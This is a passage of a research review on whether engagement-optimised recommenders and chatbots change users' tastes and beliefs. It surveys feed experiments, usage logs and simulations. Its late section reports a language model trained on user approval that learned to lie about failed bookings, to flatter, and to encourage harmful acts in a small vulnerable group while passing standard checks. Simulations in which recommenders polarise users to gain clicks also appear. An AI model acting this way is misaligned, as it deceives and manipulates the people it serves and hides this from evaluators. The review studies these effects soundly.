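Other experiments leave the platform's algorithm in place and move particular posts up or down. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X with a browser extension during the 2024 presidential campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024). A language model scored each political post on eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence. Posts that showed at least four of the eight made up about 11% of what participants saw before the experiment began.

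The experiment lasted ten days, with three days of ordinary use followed by seven of altered feeds. A test of showing people fewer of these posts had 727 participants, and a test of showing them more had 529. Each test had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

| | Feelings towards the other party, the day after the experiment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 2.11 degrees warmer | 0.15 to 4.06 |
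| More hostile posts | 2.48 degrees colder | 0.17 to 4.79 colder |

Both intervals come close to zero, so neither result would be very convincing alone. But the researchers had predicted both directions in advance, and the two tests used different people, which makes a chance result less likely. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which suggests that few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), the final version published in *Science*, reports a shift of about two points in either direction and no detectable difference between the parties.

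Piccardi and colleagues also placed short surveys inside the feed. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated themselves about five points less angry and nearly four points less sad, on scales from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated themselves angrier and sadder by similar amounts. These differences were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment. The change in feelings towards the other party lasted at least until that survey, but the researchers didn't follow people after that.

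This result doesn't conflict with the null result for affective polarisation in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. Switching on X's algorithm changes the whole feed, and much of what it adds is entertainment, whereas Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to one kind of post by about 91%. Their experiment shows that changing exposure to these posts changes people's feelings, but it doesn't show how much X's own ranking contributes to those feelings.

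Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried the same technique on a larger scale. For up to six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people used desktop versions of Facebook, Reddit and X with either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Some alternatives promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, some replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties or challenge stereotypes about them, and one added news from a range of credible outlets.

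Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, which narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues call this similar to the 2.1 degrees in the earlier X experiment, but that figure measured only warmth towards the other party. In their study, people also cooled towards their own party, so their feelings towards the other party must have changed by less than 1.5 degrees.

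The statistical evidence is modest. Of the ten main outcomes the researchers had listed in advance, three showed significant effects, and polarisation only just passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The researchers detected no effect on empathy for the other party or on support for political violence. However, all five alternatives moved polarisation in the same direction, and a platform could make the treatment stronger, because people do most of their scrolling on phones, which the experiment didn't reach.

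The version that added news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, one of the two largest effects, but didn't measurably improve people's knowledge of the news. People may have warmed to the other party without learning many facts, or they may have learned things about it that the quiz didn't cover.

With the changed feeds, reports of positive experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations overall, mainly among people who got added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so X's default ranking did not maximize these desktop users' active time.

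Unlike these studies, an experiment on the social network Bluesky compared a feed designed for engagement with alternatives that the researchers had also built. They assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). One feed ranked posts by engagement, one showed them in chronological order, and one gave less weight to politically extreme users. *Detox for social media*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, reports that the engagement feed amplified moral outrage and political content, based on an analysis of about 20 million posts.

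*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* argues that this kind of ranking makes people overestimate how hostile the two parties are to each other. That would be a change in belief about other people. It could lead someone to dislike the other party more, but correcting the belief might be enough to reverse the dislike.

It is also unclear how long the changes in feeling last once a feed returns to normal. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after their experiment ended, and Stray and colleagues took their final measurements while the altered feeds were still running.

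## What usage records of deployed systems show

Most of the experiments on feeds lasted weeks or months, which may be too short to detect a slow change in taste. Platforms have records, or logs, of what people did over many years. A typical log has one row per event, listing the account, the item, the time and perhaps a star rating or the number of seconds played.

Most logs available to outside researchers don't include what the system offered, so researchers can't tell whether a listener played more jazz because the service offered more of it or because the listener chose it more often when it was offered. Even with a log that includes the offers, researchers can't fully separate taste from supply, because the service offers more of whatever people play.

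Logs also tend to start too late to show what people liked before they saw any recommendations. A shop's records of a customer, for example, begin when the customer arrives, and the page already has recommendations on it. The records end when people leave, so a study of long-standing users misses those who left because they were bored.

### Narrower viewing and more similar libraries

*Exploring the filter bubble* (2014) followed users of the film site MovieLens to see whether the films each user watched became more alike. According to a blog post by Nguyen (2014), the researchers dropped each user's first 15 ratings, which the site had prompted, and the next three months of ratings, when users might still have been adding films they saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were. They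 compared users who had taken recommendations in at least half their blocks with users who had never taken any.

Both groups' viewing narrowed over time, but it narrowed less among people who took recommendations. They also rated films more highly.

But the users chose whether to take recommendations, and adventurous viewers may be more willing to try them. The comparison also leaves out everyone who took recommendations occasionally.

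The narrowing that Nguyen calls "the natural state of developing preferences" may not involve any change in preferences. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) simulates users who judge unfamiliar items by their experience of similar ones, so they tend to stay with the kinds they know. In these simulations, recommendations widen each user's range of choices but also make different users' choices more alike.

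*Recommender Systems and their Effects on Consumers* (Fleder, Hosanagar and Buja, 2011) found that real users became more alike. The researchers studied an add-on for Apple's iTunes that suggested six artists similar to the one playing. When someone registered, the add-on uploaded the dated history of their music library, so the researchers could see what people had added before they got any recommendations.

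The study compared 1,794 people who registered in March 2007 with 858 who registered in May or later. It counted two people as linked if both had added songs by the same artist.

| | January–February | March–April |
|---|---|---|
| Songs added, March registrants | 215,749 | 326,640 |
| Pairs linked, March registrants | 23% | 46% |
| Songs added, later registrants | 106,431 | 97,553 |
| Pairs linked, later registrants | 19% | 19% |

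People who add 50% more songs are more likely to have an artist in common, whatever their tastes. To remove this effect, Fleder and colleagues randomly sampled as many of the later songs as there were earlier ones. The share of pairs of people with an artist in common then rose only from 23% to 27%.

That correction is probably too large. The researchers sampled with replacement, so some songs were drawn twice and others not at all, which removed some artists from people's lists. The same procedure cut the later registrants' starting figure from 19% to 12%, although they had added only about 3% more songs per person than the March group. The March group's 23% came from complete lists, so the mix of music may have converged by more than four points.

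The 2011 paper calls this remaining convergence a "taste effect". The journal version, *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?* (Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, 2014), renames it a "product mix effect" and lists changed preferences and people hearing about new artists as possible causes. The new name is better because two people could end up with more artists in common even if neither had changed what they enjoyed. The add-on based its suggestions on the current artist, so two people playing the same band would see much the same six names.

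People also chose when to install the add-on, and some may have done so because they had become more interested in music, though Hosanagar and colleagues compared them with people who installed it soon afterward.

### Barrier-to-Exit on Amazon

A person's taste can change while the recommender keeps acting on the old one. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, asked whether Amazon had made it harder for readers to move away from their old tastes. Amazon's motive would be the one Russell described, that predictable customers are worth more.

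Rystrøm used Barrier-to-Exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury proposed in 2019 to measure how much effort a user must make to show that their preferences in a category have changed.

First, each reader gets a preference score for a category, such as thrillers, in each period:

score = sum over the books rated of (relevance to the category × stars given)

A five-star book with relevance 1 and a four-star book with relevance 0.5 give a score of 5 + 2 = 7. Second, the reader's recent scores set an upper and a lower threshold:

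thresholds = average recent score ± 2 standard deviations

Third, when a reader's score falls from above the upper threshold to below the lower one, Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the scores in between. If those scores are 6, 5 and 4, the barrier is 15. If the score drops below the lower threshold right after the 6, the barrier is 6.

Rystrøm measured Barrier-to-Exit in Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. The statistical model allowed for how many ratings each person had made and for differences between users and between categories. Barrier-to-Exit grew by about 1.8% a year, which compounds to about 43% over 20 years.

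The data cover about 15 million people, but only 50,626, or about one in 300, had a usable score. (The paper gives 0.1%, which seems to divide by the number of ratings rather than people.) To qualify, a reader needed more than 20 ratings and had to fall from above one threshold to below the other. Anyone whom Amazon had successfully kept on thrillers would never do so, so the analysis excludes the people who faced the highest barrier. It also excludes people who switched too abruptly to have any scores in between. The early years have few observations, which makes a 20-year trend fragile.

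Barrier-to-Exit is also meant to describe the system more than the user. The thresholds represent what the recommender predicts about a reader, and the sum represents how much activity it takes to change that prediction. Everyone in the sample had already changed what they rated, so a high barrier means the change took a lot of activity, not that Amazon had shaped their taste.

The barrier is an indirect measure even of the recommender system. Amazon's recommender probably relies mainly on purchases and browsing, and the dataset contains neither. The barrier would also rise if readers began to lose interest in a genre more gradually, even if the software stayed the same. Rystrøm accepts that the study offers no "smoking gun" for manipulation.

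### Sending automated accounts through YouTube

With accounts they control, researchers can measure a system's response to a change of direction more directly. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) gave bots (automated accounts) the viewing histories of real people.

In one experiment on YouTube, bots watched 30 or 120 videos from the history of someone who watched a lot of far-right material, then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar recommendations after 30 to 40 of the centrist's videos, however many videos the bots had watched before. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially for bots with the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. Most people change their habits less completely than these bots did,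 so YouTube would probably take longer to adjust to them.

The main experiment was designed to separate the effect of YouTube's algorithm from that of users' own choices. An ordinary audit, in which a bot clicks on whatever YouTube recommends, can show that the recommendations are partisan, but not whether a person would have watched something more partisan without them. Viewing records contain what people watched but not what YouTube offered.

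Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore started four bots on the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had really watched. The others followed fixed rules: take the top sidebar recommendation, take a random one from the sidebar, or take a random one from the homepage. The researchers calculated

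user's own contribution = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

They did this for 125 histories, 93 of them from the far-right group. On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the person had. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. It was also larger when the person had just watched several far-right videos close together. Such bursts predict more partisan viewing later, and this result suggests that the later viewing reflects a change in the person's interests rather than an excessive shift in YouTube's recommendations.

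This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 weren't pushing these viewers further right than they were already going, but much weaker evidence about where their preferences came from. The real people had built up their histories on YouTube with its recommendations switched on. If a recommendation in 2020 had given someone a lasting interest in far-right channels, this method would attribute their later viewing to their own preferences. The experiments that switched off a feed's algorithm would also have missed effects that had already set in.

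The comparison is also between a person who chooses videos and a bot that follows recommendations, and neither shows what a person would watch without a recommender. A person can pick the most extreme video from a mostly moderate list. Because the bots have no tastes to change, audits of this kind can show what a system offers but not how months of those offers affect a viewer.

The results are also limited because the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, the histories came only from desktop computers, and YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce borderline content.

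### Repeated plays on Deezer

Music logs are better than film logs for studying acquired tastes, because people replay songs far more often than they rewatch films. In *Discovery Dynamics*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) used records from the streaming service Deezer to look for the upside-down U found in laboratory studies, where liking rises with repeated exposure and then falls. They took seven albums released on the same day in November 2021 and followed 125,000 users who came across at least one of the songs 40 times within two months. They counted a play of 30 seconds or more as a sign of interest.

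They fitted the equation

interest = 0.7952 + 0.0048x − 0.0002x²

where x is the number of exposures so far, and used the normal distribution to turn interest into a probability of listening. Interest peaks at x = 0.0048 ÷ (2 × 0.0002) = 12 exposures.

The curve rises and then falls, as expected, but the rise is very small. According to the equation, the chance that someone listens for 30 seconds goes from 78.9% at the second exposure to 79.5% at the twelfth, then falls to 74.8% by the fortieth. Sguerra and colleagues acknowledge that the equation doesn't fit the data perfectly, so the true rise may be somewhat larger. Still, the fitted curve is stronger evidence that people tire of songs than that they grow to like them.

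The selection of users probably hides some of the liking that repetition creates. Anyone who meets a new song 40 times in two months is probably already a fan, and people who gave up after three plays aren't in the data. A comparison with 30 classic rock albums supports the idea that the rise depends on unfamiliarity. Most listeners would have known those albums, and the chance of listening to them only declined.

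Sguerra and colleagues suggest that a service could estimate how many times a listener needs to hear a song before their interest peaks, and plan repeated recommendations accordingly. *Ex2Vec* (2023), a follow-up, uses the exposure effect to describe both songs and listeners. A service using such estimates might deliberately repeat a song until people came to like it, instead of dropping it after the first skip.

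### How listeners enter a new genre

*Modeling Musical Genre Trajectories through Pathlet Learning* (Marey, Laclau and colleagues, 2025) also uses Deezer data, but tracks listening by genre instead of by song. It analysed 2,000 listening histories covering 17 months. Much of the change between periods came from genres appearing in or disappearing from a person's listening. But the paper defines taste for a genre as its share of a person's plays, so one play is enough to make a genre appear.

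Moscati, Afchar and colleagues (2025), in *Familiarizing with Music*, studied what people play when they explore kinds of music that are new to them. They sorted songs into 128 clusters, based on which songs people put together in playlists, and examined a year of listening by 4,070 users. People tended to enter a new cluster through songs that were more popular than the cluster's average and less typical of it. Over the next few songs, they moved towards less popular and more typical ones.

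This looks like someone acquiring a taste, starting with the hits and working up to music that only enthusiasts play, but it would also happen if Deezer put the hits at the top of its lists or if people ran out of hits. Moscati and colleagues also removed every song that a user had played only once, which excludes many of the songs that people tried and didn't enjoy.

The data also included survey answers, which most logs lack. People who agreed that unfamiliar styles intrigued them explored about 8.5 new clusters in a week, compared with 7 for those who disagreed most strongly. Across all users, the correlation between stated interest and exploration was only 0.06, so asking people what they want from music evidently doesn't measure the same thing as recording what they play.

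### Early fans on Last.fm

In *Before They Were Cool*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) give an example of how easily someone could mistake an ordinary pattern in a log for a change of taste. They used the records of 594,415 people on Last.fm, a site that logs what its users play, to test whether early fans desert an artist who suddenly becomes popular. They found 78 cases in which the number of people discovering an artist had at least tripled without a new release. In one case, the surge in new listeners came after the film *Drive* used a song by the electronic musician Kavinsky.

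In the year after these surges, the artist's share of early fans' listening fell by 51%, compared with 55% for similar artists who had no surge. The surges therefore don't appear to have driven early fans away. When researchers select people because they listened to an artist a lot in one period, those people will usually listen to that artist less in the next.

| In the six months after the surge | Early fans of the artist | Early fans of similar artists |
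|---|---|---|
| Active fans who stopped playing the artist | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Lapsed fans who came back | 29.6% | 25.0% |

In the six months before the surge, the two groups had stopped listening and returned at nearly the same rates. Averages over the whole audience were also misleading. Although the early fans were more loyal, plays per listener fell by 9% relative to the comparison artists because the audience now included many newcomers.

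Chen and colleagues think the film or television programme simply reminded people of an artist they already knew. Early fans played more of the song that had drawn the crowd, and 61% of those who played it afterwards had already played it in the previous year. A recommender that brings back a forgotten band would produce the same pattern in the records, even if nobody's liking for the band changed. But the surges weren't random, and we can't tell from the data what the fans felt.

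### Which patterns would count

Some patterns in usage records are just as likely whether or not tastes change. Others rule out at least some of the alternatives.

| Pattern | Is it evidence of a changed taste? |
|---|---|
| A person's choices narrow over the years | No. People learn what suits them, and narrowing occurs among those who ignore recommendations |
| Users have more items in common | No. The system may be showing them the same things |
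| A genre's share of plays rises | No. The service may be offering more of it |
| A person accepts more of a genre's unfamiliar songs while the selection on offer stays the same | Some. This rules out supply, but the person may have learned about the genre or formed a habit |
| A person still chooses the genre on a new service that has no data about them | Some. This rules out the old software's influence on the menu, but not knowledge or habit |
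| People who got more of a genre by chance later enjoy unfamiliar, unlabelled songs from it more than others do | Yes, provided the two groups' ratings were similar at the start |

Detecting the last pattern requires random assignment and a question to users about enjoyment. A platform could add both to its ordinary records, but a researcher can't recover either from an old log.

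## Whether optimising for engagement rewards changing people

Experiments and usage records show, at best, what happened to people. Russell argues that a system trained to get clicks will change its users if changed users click more. A recommender could shift tastes by accident, so observing a shift doesn't establish that training rewarded it. Training could also reward shifting tastes even if no current system is able to exploit that reward. Researchers have therefore tested Russell's claim mostly in simulations, where they can see exactly what training rewards.

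### Twenty recommendations

Suppose a feed makes 20 recommendations to one user. It can show her varied content, which she clicks half the time, or content from a single niche. At first she clicks niche content only 40% of the time, but each showing raises that by 5 percentage points, up to 90%.

A myopic system maximises the chance of the next click. It compares 50% with 40%, shows varied content every time and expects 10 clicks. A long-horizon system maximises the total. If it shows only niche content, it expects

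0.40 + 0.45 + … + 0.90 + (9 × 0.90) = 15.25 clicks

The niche strategy loses clicks on the first two recommendations, draws level overall after five and is ahead from then on.

Engineers often set how far ahead a system looks with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A click one step later counts for γ times as much as a click now, a click two steps later for γ², and so on. At γ = 0 the system is myopic. Ignoring the 90% ceiling, showing niche content over a long series pays when

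gain per showing × γ/(1 − γ) > starting gap in click rates

Here the gain is 5 points and the gap is 10, so it pays once γ exceeds about 0.67.

Now suppose niche content starts at 55%.

| Niche content starts at | Myopic system | Long-horizon system |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Shows varied content, 10 clicks | Shows niche content, 15.25 clicks |
| 55% | Shows niche content, 16.6 clicks | Shows niche content, 16.6 clicks |

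In the second case the myopic system changes her just as much, although its calculation ignores the change. This could happen even if her click rate on niche content started at 40%. If the system showed her niche content three times just to gather data, the rate would reach 55%, and a myopic system with up-to-date estimates would then keep showing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an earlier version of the paper Russell co-wrote, likewise warns that long-horizon training creates incentives to manipulate preferences, but that myopic systems can also shift them in undesirable ways.

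A feed that moves someone into a niche is not by itself evidence that optimising for engagement rewards changing people. Better evidence would be a system that passes over content she is more likely to click now and makes up the lost clicks only because she changes. Even then, she might click more often because she has learned what the niche offers, not because she has come to like it more.

### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

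In the first version of the example, changing the user increases the reward for whichever system the company installs, but the myopic one can't learn this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call such an incentive "hidden" in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In auto-induced distributional shift, a system changes the data it will later receive, as when a recommender alters its own users. Krueger et al. show that an apparently harmless change to the training method can reveal a hidden incentive.

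In their simplest demonstration, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In the standard game, each player gains by defecting, or betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here, defecting gains the learner half a point immediately but loses it a full point in the next round. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

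Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though each still learned only from immediate rewards. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so the replacement step copied them.

A company might create a similar selection step without noticing. If it runs two myopic rankers for a month and keeps the one with more viewing time, its choice depends partly on how each ranker changed its users. But choosing between two versions is far weaker selection than repeatedly copying the winners from a large population.

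The researchers also simulated a news site. They designed it so that showing an article raised a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked the top article visited more often. They trained the recommender only to predict clicks accurately. Population-based training made its predictions improve faster, and readers' interests also shifted faster and further. But among systems of equal accuracy, the extra shift appeared only above 60% accuracy. Below that, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training.

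Much of the change was in who used the site. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually dominated. A site can therefore get a more predictable audience by driving away the readers it predicts badly, without changing anyone's taste.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating learners among separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's actions benefited the learner that replaced it. This worked in the small tests but not on the simulated news site.

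### Polarising users first and serving them later

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines recommender systems designed to plan ahead. These systems use reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of actions. A recommendation in a feed can increase that total by producing engagement directly, or by changing the user's interests so that later recommendations produce more engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the second route user tampering.

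Under the paper's definition, a system exploits tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one the same training would have produced in an imaginary world where recommendations don't affect users' preferences. This matches the incentive claim closely, because the test is whether the effect on the user explains the recommendation. But the definition doesn't isolate taste, because the paper uses "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably.

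In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts out clicking 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each post from the opposing side raises users' chance of clicking posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

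With left-wing users, the trained system followed a consistent pattern:

1. For about the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist posts, and the responses revealed which kind of user it had.
2. For about the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked.
3. For the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts to users who were now more left-wing.

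It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it couldn't profitably polarise, it kept to centrist posts.

The second stage is the kind of sacrifice that would support Russell's argument. Showing the strongly left-wing user seven or eight right-wing posts in place of left-wing ones would lose about two clicks. If her click rate on left-wing posts then rose from 40% to the 75% maximum, the last 15 recommendations would get about five more clicks.

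But a cruder system, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had the best record, did about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced systems that tampered even though an alternative offered similar rewards. A sceptic could reply that if tampering barely beats a crude rule, the incentive for it is weak. The comparison doesn't settle how strong the incentive is, because the crude system polarised users a little too, since about three of its ten random posts would come from the opposing side.

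The simulation shows that a standard learning method will find and use this kind of influence when it exists and increases the method's reward. That it exists in real people, and how much it increases the reward, were assumptions.

### Feedback loops that need no planning

Other researchers have modelled the loop in the second version of the worked example, where a system follows a user's interests and strengthens them as it does so. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in an item by a number μ, which is positive if she is interested and negative if she isn't. In their simplest model, each showing changes it like this:

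next μ = (1 + k) × μ + b

Suppose b is 0, k is 0.1 and μ starts at 1. After ten showings μ is 2.6, and after 20 it is 6.7. Her click rate, which the paper's simulations calculate as 1/(1 + e^−μ), rises from 73% to 93% and then to 99.9%. If μ had started at −1, her click rate would have fallen from 27% to 7% after ten showings. If k is −0.1 instead, she drifts back towards indifference from either starting point.

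Interest therefore grows without limit when k is above 0, because liking an item makes people like it more, and settles down when k is between −2 and 0, because liking wears off. In a more general version with random changes, interest goes to an extreme if each showing raises it by at least some fixed amount on average once it is high enough, and lowers it by at least some fixed amount on average once it is low enough.

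Jiang and colleagues call the conditions for such drift "very mild". The phrase better fits a weaker result in the paper, which is only that interest will exceed any given limit at some point. An interest that nearly always returned to normal would also exceed any limit at some point if it had occasional random jumps of every size.

They then simulated 5,000 rounds, in each of which a system showed a user five of 100 items. A system that chose items at random shifted her interests most slowly. A myopic system, which always showed her current favourites, shifted them faster. A system that ignored her current interests and showed the items whose appeal would grow most with exposure shifted them fastest, and this strategy also gets the most clicks in the long run. In this model, people's tastes drift even when the system doesn't optimise for the long run, and optimising for long-run clicks speeds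 up the drift.

In the paper's simulation, a click lowered interest in about half the items, as when someone tires of a song. Interest in those items would correct itself, so the paper's own conditions don't support its claim that interest in every item runs to an extreme.

Jiang and colleagues suggest continually adding new items so that no item is recommended indefinitely. Large platforms already do this. But an "item" in the model can also be a whole category, such as jazz, and adding new jazz tracks doesn't stop a system from recommending jazz indefinitely.

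In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues object that this model treats items as unrelated, whereas a real recommender uses a response to one item to predict responses to similar ones. Their own model includes such a recommender and assumes that users always feel slightly more strongly than it predicts, in whichever direction they already lean.

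If the user is moderately impressionable, the system might predict a 62% chance that she likes a video when the true chance is 79%. If the system corrects its estimate to 79%, the formula then puts the true chance at 85%, so the estimate is too low again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that her estimated preferences get stronger at every step, as long as the items vary enough and she isn't completely indifferent to begin with. The estimates stay constant only at total indifference, and the slightest preference moves them away from it. Preferences that always get stronger can still level off, however, and the paper leaves their rate of growth as an open question.

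They also ran an experiment on Facebook, where three of them worked. It covered people who had seen borderline nudity in more than a quarter of their videos in a week. For three weeks, Facebook cut the ranking scores of such videos by 90% for one group of 37,000 and left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. The first group saw fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

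That result counts against the incentive claim in this case. If the ranking had shown these users borderline videos because doing so increased their engagement, showing fewer should have reduced it. It seems more likely that the system's estimate of their interest in these videos was too high. Kalimeris and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's liking for the videos had changed.

### Boredom and other limits

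Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that both models have too little basis in psychology. They criticise the Jiang model for predicting unlimited interest, which isn't plausible. They criticise the Kalimeris model for letting the system's estimate of a preference change the preference directly, when a person responds to the videos she sees and not to the estimate.

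One thing missing from models of runaway interest is that people get used to what they enjoy. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners' enjoyment of songs fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. They propose equations for several psychological effects, including mere exposure, which pulls taste towards whatever the person has just seen, and hedonic adaptation, which pulls it back towards a personal baseline. Together these two give

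change in taste = 0.1 × (item − taste) + 0.01 × (baseline − taste)

where the two numbers are strengths that the paper uses in its simulations. If a system showed the same item forever, taste would move 91% of the way towards it and stop. If the system then stopped showing the item and exposure had no further effect, half the shift would disappear within 69 steps.

These equations are also simplifications. Their version of mere exposure leaves out the drop in liking after many exposures that many laboratory studies have found. Curmei and colleagues don't claim that the equations fit real users, and they say the equations need testing against data.

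Their most interesting result suggests that an engagement-trained system could gain from changing people. They simulated a recommender that showed only items lying in the direction in which the user's taste had last moved, and her taste kept circling through the range of available content. She gave higher ratings and consumed a more varied mix than with a standard recommender. These gains came from keeping her taste moving, whereas Russell expected systems to make people more extreme and predictable. A company that monitored only engagement and variety would have seen both improve.

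### Language models trained for approval

The incentive claim also applies to chatbots, because companies can train them on users' reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get the equivalent of a thumbs up from other language models playing the users. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards replies that were rated well and away from those rated badly.

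The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal and who rewarded encouragement. When a booking tool failed, it either told users that it had made the booking or tried to talk them out of the trip. When users asked about politics, it agreed with their views, however extreme.

The model mostly told users what they already hoped to hear rather than changing what they wanted, which is closer to a myopic recommender matching existing tastes. One setting did reward influence. Users in it were undecided about a harmful act, such as trying smoking, and those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

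In the best-known result from "On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback", only 2% of the simulated users in therapy conversations rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Those users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harm in that group while treating nearly everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. An average over all users can hide this kind of influence, just as the average taste of a platform's users might stay the same while a few people changed a great deal.

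Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Removing harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and discouraged people from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

Nearly all of these results came from training on conversations of one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but training at that length was unstable, so this is weak evidence about what a well-trained long-horizon system would do. The experiments show that a model can learn to find people who reward manipulation, but they don't show how common such people are, because they had no human users. The next section covers trials of chatbots with real users.

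More recent work has focused on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training also makes them more sycophantic. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable result of rewarding approval and points to OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates. These withdrawals are better evidence than a simulation that sycophancy occurs in real products.

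Flattery matches what people already think, but *Position* also describes how it might change their beliefs. In reported cases of delusion, users voiced fear or doubt about an unusual idea, the chatbot kept affirming it, and users came to treat that support as part of their evidence that the idea was true. If that account is right, agreement that was rewarded immediately also strengthened a belief over time, without the chatbot needing to plan ahead. These reports describe individual cases and concern beliefs, not tastes.

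### The sceptical reply

Freitas-Groff's main argument against Russell is that, although changing people could increase engagement in principle, the gain would be too small to detect beside the much larger gain from showing people what they already want.

The worked example supports Russell because it assumes each showing adds 5 percentage points. In the curve that Sguerra and colleagues fitted to Deezer's records, repetition added only about 0.6 points in total. With an increase that small, a system could never make up a 10-point starting gap, however far ahead it planned. It would benefit only from favouring songs already within about half a point of the best alternative.

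Better matching increases clicks immediately. If the software finds something that the user would already click 60% of the time, 20 recommendations bring 12 clicks instead of 10, with no early loss of clicks to make up. The celebrity videos that Luo and colleagues studied are probably a real example.

Sceptics can also explain the behaviour that worries Russell without assuming influence. Provocative posts get clicks immediately, so a system would promote them even if they had no effect on anyone's later opinions. Finding them in a feed therefore doesn't show that training rewarded the system for changing users.

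People also ignore some of what they are offered. Automated accounts that follow every recommendation end up with more extreme content, yet studies of real users find that recommendations aren't the main route to it. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West explain the difference by proposing that most people don't want such content and pass over it, and the system may then recommend it less.

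This is a strong argument against the claim that recommenders were already changing users on a large scale for profit. It is weaker as a prediction, for several reasons.

The Deezer figure comes mostly from existing fans, so it probably understates how much liking can grow. If some tastes in music or film grow as much as the babies' taste for disliked vegetables did, continuing to recommend things people first refuse could eventually increase engagement a lot. A system optimising for immediate engagement would stop after the early refusals, but one optimising over a long enough period would continue.

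Noise is also less of an obstacle for a large platform than for a researcher. An ordinary statistical test needs about 72,000 people per group to detect the 0.6-point rise on Deezer reliably, and the platform that Luo and colleagues studied has far more users than that. Working out which recommendation caused a change is harder than detecting it. At 400 videos a day, a user receives about 12,000 in a month, and a learning system would have to connect next month's clicks to the few videos that influenced them.

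Finally, the gains from better matching may shrink as predictions improve. Once a system has found nearly everything a user already likes, changing her may be one of the few ways left to raise her engagement. The news-site simulation by Krueger and colleagues is consistent with this, since the extra shift in users appeared only among the more accurate systems. But the researchers had made the simulated readers easy to influence, so we can't use the 60% threshold to estimate a real one.

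### What companies have disclosed about long-horizon training

The sceptical reply is strongest for systems that maximise the user's next response, as X's published ranking code appears to do. But for years companies have also used systems that optimise over longer periods.

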